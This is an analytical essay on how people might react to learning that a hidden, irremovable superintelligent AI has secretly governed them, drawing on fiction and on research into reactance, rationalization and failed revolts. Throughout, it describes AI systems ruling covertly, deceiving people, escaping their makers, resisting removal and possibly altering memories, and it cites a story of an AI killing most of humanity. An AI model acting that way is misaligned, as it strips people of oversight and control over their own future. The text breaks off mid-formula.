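# How the public might react to discovering a hidden AI guardian that cannot be removed

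## What a hidden, irremovable guardian is and how people might react to its discovery

A hidden guardian is a superintelligent AI (one far beyond humans in every kind of intellectual task) that secretly steers human affairs toward what it judges to be humanity's good. It is irremovable if the people it rules have no way to end its rule, whether by vote, lawsuit, sabotage or uprising. As far as anyone knows, no such AI exists. Science fiction writers and AI researchers have described versions of it since at least 1950, often to ask whether its rule would be good for people. How people would react to discovering it is a separate question. They might be furious, give up, or adapt to it and carry on with their lives. Psychology and history offer some indirect grounds for guessing which.

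### Where the idea comes from

The cosmologist Max Tegmark called this scenario the "protector god" in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, one of twelve futures he described with or without superintelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as an almost omniscient and omnipotent AI that tries to make people as happy as possible and steps in only where it can "preserve our feeling of control of our own destiny". The AI also "hides well enough that many humans even doubt the AI's existence".

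The AI stays hidden because people are happier when they feel they run their own affairs, so discovery destroys the feeling that hiding was meant to protect. People would learn that something rules them and that it had judged them better off not knowing. If many humans doubt that it exists, presumably some already suspect that it does, and the discovery might come more as vindication for people whose neighbors thought they were cranks than as a surprise.

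Two other scenarios on the list look like possible outcomes of people discovering a protector god. In what Tegmark calls the benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people think this is a good thing. In the zookeeper scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. But Conn's descriptions include these reactions without giving a reason to expect one over the other.

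Isaac Asimov told a story of discovery much earlier, in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In the year 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines each run the economy of one region of the Earth, and they have begun to make small mistakes. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices that the mistakes keep hurting people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines. He suspects the Society of disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to win power back for humans, and he wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. They slightly harm a few opponents so that they can go on guiding everybody else, and they hide this because the truth would provoke anger and resistance.

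The Machines expect outrage. Of the two people who learn the secret, Byerley is horrified, at least at first, that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin is calm. She argues that economic and natural forces always pushed people around, and that now there will at least be plenty for all and no more wars. The story ends without the public finding out. A novelist's guess about how two characters would react is weak evidence, and Asimov was not neutral. New Ohio Review's *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots* (2018) argues that he ultimately favored rule by robots because he trusted the objective laws built into them, even though a machine that puts humanity's welfare above human orders can overrule voters as easily as it can overrule its makers.

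*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a view similar to Calvin's, that humanity cannot lose control it never had. This is incomplete as consolation because the guardian, unlike a drought, made choices and kept them secret, so people can demand an explanation from it. People also tend to react differently to an injury that someone decided on than to the same injury caused by bad luck.

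In *The Last Invention of Man*, a story by Tegmark in Nautilus, humans keep the AI secret. A group inside a company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to expand into more and more of the world economy, hiding behind invented film suppliers, shell companies and hired spokespeople. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet so that it cannot escape. They also believe that if powerful governments found out, they would even resort to kidnapping to shut the project down or steal the code. Discovery is dangerous to the Omegas because there are people to arrest and a server room to raid, which would not be true of a guardian that rules by itself and that nobody can switch off.

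Readers of an AI-safety forum have discussed a story that is somewhat closer to this scenario. An AI that values human welfare escapes its makers, seizes control of the world and announces that it is a benevolent dictator. Many people in the story are nervous, but nobody seriously challenges it. The AI reduces war and crime and works on curing cancer, but later kills 85 percent of humanity to protect the environment. One reader objected that a capable AI would more likely rule secretly through human beings, so that its rule would look like agreement among the world's elites. If that is right, people who discovered the guardian would have to work out which decisions of the past decades were its own and which were their politicians', and the politicians could blame it for their own bad decisions.

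The closest polling evidence consists of opinions about imagined futures. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports how the first 14,866 respondents to a questionnaire accompanying Tegmark's book answered questions about who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of twelve scenarios they preferred. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom presumably found the survey through the book, so they do not represent any country's public. The larger problem is that someone who chooses the "protector god" scenario from a list knows about the guardian beforehand and has in a sense agreed to it, while a citizen who learns of it from the news had no such knowledge and gave no such agreement.

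*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, covers a related question. Most respondents did not support building human-level AI until someone can prove it safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64 percent wanted none until then, or none ever, and only 5 percent backed fast, unregulated development. (The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, argues for legal limits on AI, so its framing calls for some caution.) An irremovable guardian is by definition not controllable, so most Americans would probably start out disapproving of one. But people who oppose building such a guardian may behave quite differently when they learn that it has been running the country for thirty years.

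### What "cannot be removed" can mean

Public reactions to the exposure of secret state programs, such as mass surveillance, are a weak guide to how people would react to discovering a guardian they could not remove. People could still vote those governments out, take them to court or, at the extreme, overthrow them. They may have shown more anger because it could help bring about change, so we can't infer from these cases how angry people would be if they had no remedy.

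How far people have lost their remedies depends on what "irremovable" means. Removal may be physically impossible because the guardian runs on hardware that nobody can reach and detects every plot as it forms. It may be possible but disastrous because power grids, hospitals and food supplies all run through the guardian, and millions would die before those systems were restored. Or people may wrongly believe that they cannot remove it.

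Asimov's Machines are closer to a guardian whose removal would be disastrous than to one that is physically impossible to remove, since peace and prosperity have come to depend on them. People in that position could still choose removal, and they would surely disagree about whether to do it. Somebody with little to lose may favor it, but a parent whose child is on a ventilator will not. Much of the anger could then fall on other people rather than on the guardian. If removal were physically impossible, people would have no such choice to argue about, though they could still dispute whether it really was impossible.

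That last dispute would be hard for people living under the guardian to settle. An AI able to steer elections could also spread the belief that resistance is hopeless, and the easiest way for it to stay in power is for nobody to try to remove it. How people feel, and much of what they do, depends on whether they believe removal is possible rather than on whether it is, just as a prisoner who never tries an unlocked door stays in his cell. Whether removal is actually possible still matters to anyone who attempts it, and it determines whether giving up is sensible or a mistake. "Believed irremovable" is the accurate term when nobody can establish more than the belief.

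Removing the guardian is also different from influencing it. People may have no way to dismiss a ruler and still have some say in what it does. The framework of Chin and colleagues helps here. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On their account this takes four things:

- the freedom to set goals and to change them;
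- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

Control in this sense comes in degrees. People can lose it at one level and keep it at another, and one group can have it while another does not. People can also have it without controlling the AI itself.

By this standard, people living under the protector god control lesser matters but not the most crucial ones. A town that wants a bridge can set itself that goal and build the bridge without interference. Humanity also wants to avoid nuclear war and does avoid it, but the guardian would have ensured that anyway, so no human being controlled the result. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower, less crucial level and still have it higher up. Under the guardian, people instead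 keep control at the lower level and have only the feeling of control at the top, which they lose when they discover the guardian. Influence could restore some actual control. If the guardian, once exposed, took public instructions on how fast to cut carbon emissions, people would regain a share in setting the goal, though they still could not dismiss the guardian.

### Outrage, resignation, accommodation and belief in legitimacy

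Outrage differs from distress in that it joins anger at a wrong to a demand that someone answer for it or that it stop. The wrong need not be material. Chin and colleagues summarize an account by Bales (2024) of how AI could disempower people, which distinguishes domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A kindly guardian might disenfranchise everyone without incapacitating anyone, and the disenfranchisement alone could outrage a citizen who has no complaints about daily life.

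Resignation means that people still disapprove but don't try to change things, because trying seems useless. Chin and colleagues list giving up at the first failed goal as one of the ways people lose control, and a population that had stopped asking for anything might throw away influence it still had.

Accommodation means adjusting one's conduct to a power, and dealing with it where that is useful, without necessarily approving of it. Believing that the power is legitimate goes further. A power is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, and in the descriptive sense if people believe it has that right. Only the belief is a reaction. It requires more than satisfaction with results, since someone can be glad of the guardian's vaccines and still deny that it ever had any right to govern.

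One person can have several of these reactions in turn. Henrik, an imaginary citizen, learns in January that a hidden guardian has been steering governments for twenty years. It prevented two wars and a pandemic, but it also arranged the result of an election in which he had campaigned for the loser. He marches every weekend and demands an inquiry into the engineers who built it. By April, investigators have established that the engineers are dead and that nobody can turn the guardian off. Henrik still objects to the guardian, but he stops marching because he no longer sees the point.

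In June the guardian opens a channel for requests. The co-operative needs a larger cod quota, so Henrik writes a careful, polite application and gets most of what he asked for. He applies again in August, though he still disapproves of the guardian as much as he did in April. In October he catches himself telling a colleague that it manages the fisheries better than any minister did, and he can hardly tell whether this is a fair comparison or whether he is starting to talk himself into accepting the guardian. In December a journalist publishes records showing that the guardian let the cannery in Henrik's home town fail for the sake of some larger plan, in the year his father lost his job there. By the weekend Henrik is protesting in the street again, with his third quota application already in the mail.

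In December, Henrik is both outraged and accommodating, and the two are consistent. A pollster who called him in May would have recorded him as resigned, and anyone judging by quota applications would think he was content under the guardian's rule. At no point in the year does he accept that the guardian has a right to rule. Henrik is a made-up example, and no one knows how common a year like his would be.

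### What can stand in for direct evidence

There is no direct evidence of how people would react, because no public has ever learned that a superintelligent AI was ruling it. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the discovery, since participants know they will soon go home. The available evidence comes from comparisons with other situations. Psychologists have imposed restrictions on people and varied how final these seemed, to see when people want the lost freedom back even more (reactance) and when they come to view the restriction more favorably because they must live with it (rationalization). Historians have studied populations under military occupation and colonial rule. Four features determine how far any of these cases applies to the guardian.

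The first thing to check is whether people believed the power would be permanent. People in an occupied country can often hope that the war will end. When nobody expects an end, people have one less reason to hold out, and those who cooperate no longer fear being held to account later.

Most rulers, including invaders, take power openly. A guardian that ruled in secret has deceived people as well as dominated them, and its concealment leaves them wondering which of their past choices were their own.

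Benevolence is harder to judge, since conquerors claim it too. The scenario assumes that the guardian means well, but its subjects would have only its word and its record as evidence. Even an excellent record would not prove good intentions, because the AI in the forum story had one before it began killing people.

The remaining feature is whether the ruler needs the people it rules. Human rulers need taxes, labor, clerks and soldiers, so a strike hurts them and gives them a reason to bargain. A guardian with its own machines may need nobody, in which case a general strike would not hurt it. But the protector god exists to make people happy, so their misery would defeat its purpose without reducing its power. People with no labor to withhold might still influence it by being visibly miserable. It could respond by giving them a say, or by making them forget what they had discovered, which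 the scenario does not rule out.

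## How people's attitudes change when a restriction is certain and permanent

When somebody takes a freedom away from people, they may want it back more than before (reactance) or come to think that the loss isn't so bad (rationalization). The public could react either way to learning about a guardian that cannot be removed. Three psychologists proposed in 2012 that the reaction depends on how final the restriction is. If they are right, knowing that the guardian is permanent might help people accept it, even though its permanence seems likely to enrage them.

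### Reactance and rationalization

The American psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of reactance in 1966. It holds that people feel an urge to win back a freedom they believe they have when someone threatens or removes it, and that the forbidden thing often becomes more attractive to them. In an experiment that Brehm and his colleagues published the same year, participants were choosing a record as a gift. Those who learned that they could not have a particular record then rated it much more desirable.

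*We're all in this together*, a study of responses to COVID-19 rules, explains that reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat to it. On that reasoning, people should react very strongly to a guardian, since many care a great deal about self-government and would have permanently lost the most important part of it.

Theories of rationalization start from a different motive. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when they hold inconsistent beliefs or act against a belief, and they reduce it by changing their minds. For example, a woman who has taken a job in a rainy city may decide that she never cared much for sunshine. System justification theory applies a similar idea to whole societies. Jost, Liviatan and colleagues describe it in *System Justification* as the claim that people are motivated to defend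 and legitimize the social systems that affect them. This would help explain why people who do badly in an economy often call it fair.

Aaron Kay, a Duke University psychologist who studies system justification, distinguishes it from acquiescence in PsyPost's *Why do people defend unjust, inept, and corrupt systems* (2011). An employee can follow a dress code while still thinking it is idiotic, but if she rationalizes it, she comes to believe the office looks better that way. People who rationalized a guardian's rule would likewise go beyond accommodating it and come closer to believing it is legitimate.

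In the master's thesis *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, Laurin (2008) points out that people in dissonance experiments rationalize decisions they have already made and can no longer change, but not decisions still ahead of them. Similarly, people who see few alternatives to their romantic partner are more committed, and committed people tend to hold flattering illusions about their partners. Injustice in your country is not much of a threat to your peace of mind if you will soon leave or the country will soon change. If you are stuck there, you have a reason to see the injustice as less bad than it looks.

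Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, used this to explain why two research traditions had contradicted each other for decades. They call a restriction absolute if it is complete, certain and permanent. A law banning all senior citizens from driving is absolute unless it exempts some drivers, still needs approval, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. Researchers on reactance had mostly studied restrictions with a way around them (the participants in Brehm's experiment could buy the record). Researchers on rationalization had mostly studied things that had already happened or that seemed unlikely to change, such as racial inequality. Perhaps both were right about the cases they studied, and people rationalize absolute restrictions but react against the rest. A guardian's rule would be about as absolute as a restriction can be.

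### Speed limits and phone bans

Laurin and colleagues tested the proposal in two experiments. In the first, 76 undergraduates read online that experts had concluded that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read instead that the law would take effect if a majority of government officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and the researchers combined these ratings into one measure of attitude.

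Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favorably (β = 0.26, p = .04), while those who thought it was only likely viewed it less favorably (β = −0.18, p = .06). β is a standardized measure of the size of the difference, and p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Psychologists usually require p to be below .05, so the evidence for reactance, which is half of the proposal, narrowly missed that standard.

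The pattern was clearer among students who often drove in the city (β = 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the likely one, both p = .02). Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction. This fits both theories, because people have no reason to fight for a freedom they don't use, or to talk themselves out of wanting it.

These results have another, more mundane possible explanation. People may assume that a law that is certain to pass is a good one because nobody objects to it, while an upcoming vote suggests that there are reasons to object. The second experiment addressed this possibility. Its 258 participants, all living in the United States, read about the dangers of using a cell phone while driving. Some read nothing about a ban, and the others read about a ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect. Half of the texts were about the United States and half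 were about India. A ban that is certain to take effect in India suggests just as strongly that such bans are sensible, but it doesn't restrict people living in the United States.

People who read that a ban on using a phone at the wheel was certain in their own country attached less importance to such phone use than people who read about the same ban in India (p < .001). When the ban was only very likely (p = .005) or somewhat likely (p = .004), people who read about their own country attached more importance to it than those who read about India. When no ban was mentioned, the country made no difference. Among Americans who read about their own country, a certain ban made phone use seem less important than no ban did (p = .02), while a very likely ban (p = .04) or a somewhat likely one (p = .001) made it seem more important.

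Attitudes were about the same whether the ban was very likely or somewhat likely, so people did not simply warm to it as it became more probable. They showed reactance even when there was only a small chance that officials would vote the ban down, but not when the ban was certain.

However, both experiments varied how certain a law was to pass, not how permanent it would be. All participants read about ordinary laws that a later government could repeal. The experiments also measured rather mild attitudes. Neither asked participants whether they were angry at the officials or would join a protest, and a driver can decide that phoning at the wheel was never very important to her and still think the government had no right to ban it.

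Laurin and colleagues warn that some restrictions, even absolute ones, might be too sudden or too abhorrent for people to rationalize, such as the American government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. News that a machine has been deciding national elections might well be more like arranged marriages than speed limits. The two experiments don't show at what point a restriction becomes too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize.

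### Being unable to leave

If rationalization comes from feeling stuck, people should also defend a country more when they can't leave it. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) tested this in three experiments in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status*, 28 Canadian women read a paragraph about emigration. Half read that leaving Canada would become easier in the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read about gender inequality in Canada, including the claim that men's starting salaries were 20 percent higher. Those who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a systemic problem with their country.

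The women were excusing something that had nothing to do with emigration. Another of the experiments got a similar result with students and their university. If the effect is real and carries over, people who feel trapped under a guardian might become more forgiving not only of the guardian but also of unequal pay or bad hospitals. But the women lived in a country that most of them presumably liked and that had not deceived them. Difficulty in leaving also differs from permanence, because people who can't emigrate can still vote to change how their country is run.

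An experiment in Laurin's thesis comes closer to testing permanence. Forty-three Canadians read a forecast of the share of women among top business executives. Some read that the share would hardly change, and others that it would rise or fall sharply. They then said how willing they were to support six community programs for disadvantaged groups, all unrelated to women in business. Laurin treated low support as a sign that people were justifying the system, because backing such a program means admitting that something needs fixing. She reports that people justified the system more when it seemed unlikely to change. However, low support is an indirect measure, since people can oppose a welfare program for many other reasons. The forecast also covered only the next three years, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a permanent condition.

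Depending on an authority may affect people's attitudes in the same way as being unable to escape it. In *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that in a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially also saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. This is a correlation, and some people may stay in a job because they respect the boss. But it suggests how people might respond to a guardian they could remove only by wrecking the hospitals and power grids that rely on it. The people who most need those services might be the first to consider its rule legitimate, even though they would also suffer most if it neglected them.

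Other research on people at the bottom of a hierarchy found much less of a tendency to defend the system. In *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013), low-status Americans were more likely than high-status ones to notice that the American system fell short of its own goals, more dissatisfied with it, and more in favor of policies that would flatten the hierarchy. They endorsed American ideals more to call for an ideal system than to defend the existing one. Some psychologists doubt that people have a special motive to justify the system, and explain the same behavior by people's attachment to their own groups. So feeling stuck may make people more inclined to defend a system, but many still don't defend it.

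### Before and after a measure takes effect

Most of the larger studies compare people's attitudes shortly before a measure takes effect with their attitudes afterward. Laurin did this with three real events in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). The smallest of the three studies looked at a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, 29 residents answered questions the day before the ban took effect, and 50 others did so the week after. The second group viewed the ban more positively.

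The more revealing study surveyed smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Two days before the ban took effect, 127 of them answered again and gave about the same estimates. Another 121 answered again two days after it took effect, and they remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported. They had apparently adjusted their memories so that the ban seemed a smaller loss.

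Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, then again in the week before his January 2017 inauguration and in the three days after it. Among people whose attitude changed after the inauguration, nearly twice as many became more positive as became more negative. Attitudes also became more positive among people who disliked his performance at the inauguration and people who had wanted another candidate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, attitudes seemed to change because the presidency felt more real to them.

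These people warmed to a presidential term they knew would end after four years, so a restriction evidently doesn't have to be permanent before people rationalize it. The change was also small. In the same three days, huge crowds marched against Trump in Washington and other cities, which a pollster looking only at the national average would have missed.

The size of the shift also depends on the issue. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while its decision to legalize same-sex marriage moved opinion less. The people who hated Roe v. Wade kept campaigning against it for almost fifty years, until the Court overturned it in 2022.

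The best evidence on timing comes from Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. They analyzed existing survey data from 49,674 people and ran six experiments with 4,629 participants, all preregistered (meaning the researchers publicly committed to their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later). According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands, and in the experiments people in Britain and Germany judged measures such as a vaccine mandate, a speed limit and taxes on alcohol and meat. Half of the participants read that the measure was about to start, and half that it had been in place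 for a year.

In both kinds of data, people showed more reactance to upcoming measures than to measures already in force. Granulo and colleagues attribute this to a shift in attention. Before a change, people think about what they personally will lose, such as a habit or some convenience. Afterward, they think less about those losses and notice more of what society gains. The researchers found that attention to personal losses partly explained the difference, and that they could change what people focused on. People who read about the benefits to society beforehand showed less reactance from the start. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a short summary of the research, reports that stressing personal losses kept the opposition going after the measure was in place.

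People who grow more favorable to a restriction are not always rationalizing. The smokers in Ontario seem to have fooled themselves, but somebody who stops dwelling on the inconvenience of a seatbelt and thinks about the lives it saves may have a more accurate view. If a guardian really has prevented wars, some of the people who warmed to it would be making excuses for their situation, while others would be noticing that they were alive because of it, and it would be hard to tell from the outside which were which.

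### Irreversible choices and permanent disability

Few studies have tested permanence itself. Two well-known ones did, but neither is about politics. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) had students in a photography course make two prints and keep one. Some could swap it for the other print over the next few days, while for the rest the choice was final. The students who could not swap ended up liking their print more. A separate group of students tended to prefer having the option to swap, and did not expect it to affect how much they would like the print.

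Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein, Aleksandra Jankovic and Peter Ubel (2009) studied patients with a new colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Some patients would have it for life, and others expected a surgeon to reverse it later. Over the first six months, the patients with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives and those with a reversible one did not, even though a permanent colostomy would ordinarily seem worse. Smith and his colleagues suggested that hope got in the way of adapting, because patients who expect a reversal have little reason to get used to the colostomy.

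The researchers could not randomly assign patients to an operation, as Gilbert and Ebert could with the prints, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Still, the two studies' findings are consistent. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interviews with patients, reports that many people adapted gradually to the stoma (the opening itself) and came to see it as necessary for survival. One patient, who had not expected the colostomy at all, found it hard to accept having it for life.

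A population could come to see a guardian in the same way, as something they have to live with to avoid a nuclear war. I expect this would be harder, though, because the people in both studies had no one to forgive for their loss. The patients lost their bowels because of a tumor and had consented to the surgery. The photography students had also agreed to take part, and they lost only a print.

### A failed replication and small samples

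Larger studies have failed to reproduce a number of well-known findings in psychology, and one of the main findings about rationalization is now in doubt. The standard test of dissonance theory is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people who freely agree to do this will shift their opinion toward what they wrote, because they have no excuse for the inconsistency. People should shift less if a researcher told them to write the essay, since that gives them an excuse. By this reasoning, people under a guardian they never chose might not rationalize much, because they could always tell themselves that they had no say.

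*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Most of the laboratories asked students to write in favor of higher tuition fees. An experimenter reminded some of the students that they could refuse and simply told others to begin. A control group was also reminded that they could refuse, but wrote about something else.

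The reminder made students feel freer to decline the essay but made no difference to their opinions afterward (d = −0.03, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations). Students who had argued for higher fees, whether or not they had a choice, were slightly less hostile to them than students who had written about something else (d = 0.26), though they still firmly opposed paying more.

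The study did not establish why the essay had an effect. The cause may have been the inconsistency, as Festinger's original theory would suggest, or the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments for five minutes. If they did persuade themselves, merely explaining the situation to their children might make people living under a guardian more approving of it.

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is a reply by members of the replication team to their critics. One objection was that even the students who received an order felt moderately free to refuse, so the experiment never compared choice with real compulsion. The team replied that researchers had counted nine earlier studies as support for dissonance theory even though those studies had the same problem or a worse one. The team is right to point out the double standard, but the objection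 still matters when applying the experiment to a guardian, because mild instructions from a polite experimenter are not much like compulsion. The team also accepts that the failure of one method does not refute dissonance theory as a whole.

Their survey of the older research is more worrying. In 104 earlier studies of this type, the average group had about 17 people. Researchers need about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of the studies had that many. Small studies often miss real effects. When journals mostly publish positive results, the published effects also tend to be too large, and some are flukes.

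The same yardstick can be applied to the studies of restrictions.

| Study | What differed between the groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Laurin and colleagues, speed limits | Whether the law was certain to pass | 76, about 25 per group |
| Laurin and colleagues, phone ban | Whether the ban was certain, and in which country | 258, about 32 per group |
| Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, emigration | Whether leaving would become harder or easier | 28, about 14 per group |
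| Laurin, forecasts of change | Whether the system would stay as it was | 43, about 11 per group |
| *Inaugurating Rationalization*, smokers | Whether the ban was in force yet | 127 before, 121 after |
| *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Trump | Whether he had taken office yet | 621, each surveyed three times |
| Granulo and colleagues, experiments | Whether the measure was in force yet | 4,629 in six experiments |

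The evidence is weakest on the points that matter most for a guardian. We can be fairly confident that people object less to ordinary measures once these are in force. The claim that certainty turns reactance into rationalization rests on two modest experiments by one team, though the second repeated the first's finding. The evidence on permanence is a small experiment with an indirect measure, plus the studies of photographs and colostomies. I think permanence probably helps people adapt, mainly because such different kinds of study agree, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of any effect.

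### Applying the findings to a guardian

A guardian would already be in force when people discovered it, and their daily lives would continue as before. They would not have spent months dreading it, the period when Granulo and colleagues found reactance to be strongest. But they would also have had no time to get used to the idea. These experiments did not test how people react to learning that a restriction, such as a speed limit, has secretly governed them for decades. People who discovered the guardian would lose the belief that they had been governing themselves, and that loss would be new to them however long the guardian had existed.

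People might protect themselves by misremembering, as the Ontario smokers did. They could easily start to believe that they had never thought their vote counted for much. That would be much harder for someone who had given ten years to a political party, and the results for frequent drivers suggest that people with more at stake react more strongly, in whichever direction.

People's reactions would also depend on how much they thought about the restriction. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants reacted against a restrictive policy only when the researchers had them focus entirely on how restrictive it was. Participants whose attention was elsewhere or divided endorsed the policy and played down the freedom it took away. In the first weeks after the discovery, people would find it hard to think about anything else. Later, most would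 have jobs and children to think about, and much of the reactance might fade for that reason alone. A journalist who kept finding individual victims could revive it. For example, the records about the cannery in Henrik's home town would turn his attention from the wars the guardian prevented to what it did to his father.

Both reactions can spread beyond the restriction that caused them. The Canadian women excused unequal pay after reading about emigration. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found that in Germany and the United States, reactance to COVID-19 vaccine mandates could make people less willing to get a flu shot or follow other protective measures. People who resented a guardian but could do nothing to it might refuse good medical advice because they suspected it came from the guardian, mostly harming themselves.

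Trust would presumably affect how people reacted. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* points out that the 2025 research did not account for people's trust in government. The measures in that research were public, whereas people would discover that the guardian had deceived everyone.

Finally, people's attitudes depend on whether they believe a restriction is permanent. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons applied their idea to the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. They suggested that citizens who feel that a regime is permanent will rationalize what it does, but may turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. A single worldwide guardian has no similar regimes whose fall could set an example, but people might not need one. In the phone experiment, Americans reacted against a ban even though it had only a small chance of failing.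 If people believed that the guardian had even a slim chance of being switched off, perhaps because of a rumor about an engineer with an old password, that might be enough to keep them from accepting it.

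## Why many would doubt that the guardian cannot be removed

Even a slim hope of removing the guardian might keep people from accepting it, so the public's reaction would depend heavily on how many believed it was permanent. Many would have good reasons to doubt that it was, and some of those who did believe it would probably protest anyway.

### Reasons to doubt the guardian's word

The claim that nobody can remove the guardian would come mostly from the guardian itself, or from experts who depend on what it lets them see. The guardian would already have deceived everyone for years about its existence, and it would benefit if people believed the claim, even if the claim were false.

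In a model from *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024), rebels tell citizens that the regime is weak. The citizens hesitate to believe them, because rebels who want to overthrow a regime would say this whether or not it was true. People would have the same reason to doubt a guardian that says it is too strong to remove, since a guardian that wanted to stay in place would say so even if it were weak.

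The guardian could try to prove that it cannot be removed by letting engineers shut down one of its data centers. If everything else kept running, this would be better evidence than a statement, but a skeptic could reply that the guardian chose which data center to offer. People could also run their own tests, but however many attempts failed, another method might still work. If hospitals depend on the guardian, a thorough test might also kill patients, so few people would want to run one.

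The guardian's discovery might also look like a failure. A protector god is supposed to stay hidden, so if journalists found it against its will, it made a mistake and may make others. If it let itself be found, it may not have shared its reason. But discovering that something exists is usually much easier than removing it, and the guardian may have put far more effort into staying in power than into hiding. Its discovery is therefore weaker evidence of vulnerability than it would probably seem at the time.

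People would also remember other rulers who seemed secure but were overthrown. The economist Timur Kuran, whose work Courtois and colleagues discuss, notes that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions and the Eastern European ones of 1989 surprised the governments, their opponents and even the participants. But all those governments needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and a guardian with its own machines might not need anyone's obedience.

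### What failed attempts would teach people

If repeated attempts to remove the guardian failed, most people might eventually be convinced that it cannot be removed. A citizen might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the guardian is removable, and that if it is, any serious attempt has a 20 percent chance of working. She would then give the first attempt a 10 percent chance. After ten failures, she should think it only about 10 percent likely that the guardian is removable, and give the next attempt about a 2 percent chance. After twenty failures, these figures fall to about 1 percent and 0.2 percent.

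But her neighbor, who believes that only a dead engineer's old password would remove the guardian, would learn nothing from those twenty failures unless somebody had tried the password. They could watch the same events for years and end up disagreeing more than they did at the start.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models how a population might learn from failed revolts. A regime falls if the share of people who attack it reaches a critical value, θ. Each person has only imprecise information about θ and attacks if the regime seems likely enough to fall to make attacking worthwhile. If the regime survives the first attack, everyone learns that θ is not very low, and nobody attacks again without new information. The more aggressive the failed attack was, the more it discourages people from trying again.

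New information can gradually weaken this lesson until another attack becomes possible. A population can therefore go through calm periods, when no attack is possible, and tense ones, when a large attack may suddenly happen, even if the regime's strength never changes. People in occupied Ukraine can get such information from news of the front. A worldwide guardian would have no front, but rumors and new technical ideas could have a similar effect.

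In this model, an irremovable guardian has a θ above 1, because it would survive even if the entire population attacked it. No smaller revolt could prove that. If 30 percent of the population rose up and failed, this would show only that θ is above 0.3, which is also true of a regime that would fall to 40 percent. People may also suspect that the guardian has become weaker since the last attempt, and as Angeletos and colleagues show, unseen changes in strength leave room for doubt after any number of failures. (A superintelligence would more likely have become stronger.)

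East Germany had a long calm period of this kind. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that 500,000 people took part in a revolt in June 1953, which the government violently suppressed. Mass demonstrations were unheard of after that until the fall of 1989, when the citizens of Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, more than 300,000 of them on November 6. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within about a year East Germany no longer existed. People may have stayed quiet for those 36 years because the failure of 1953 persuaded them that the government would last, or because they were afraid of what it would do to them. The calm would have looked the same from the outside in either case.

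### When it makes sense to resist

A simple model separates hope from fear. A person resists when

pB + E > C

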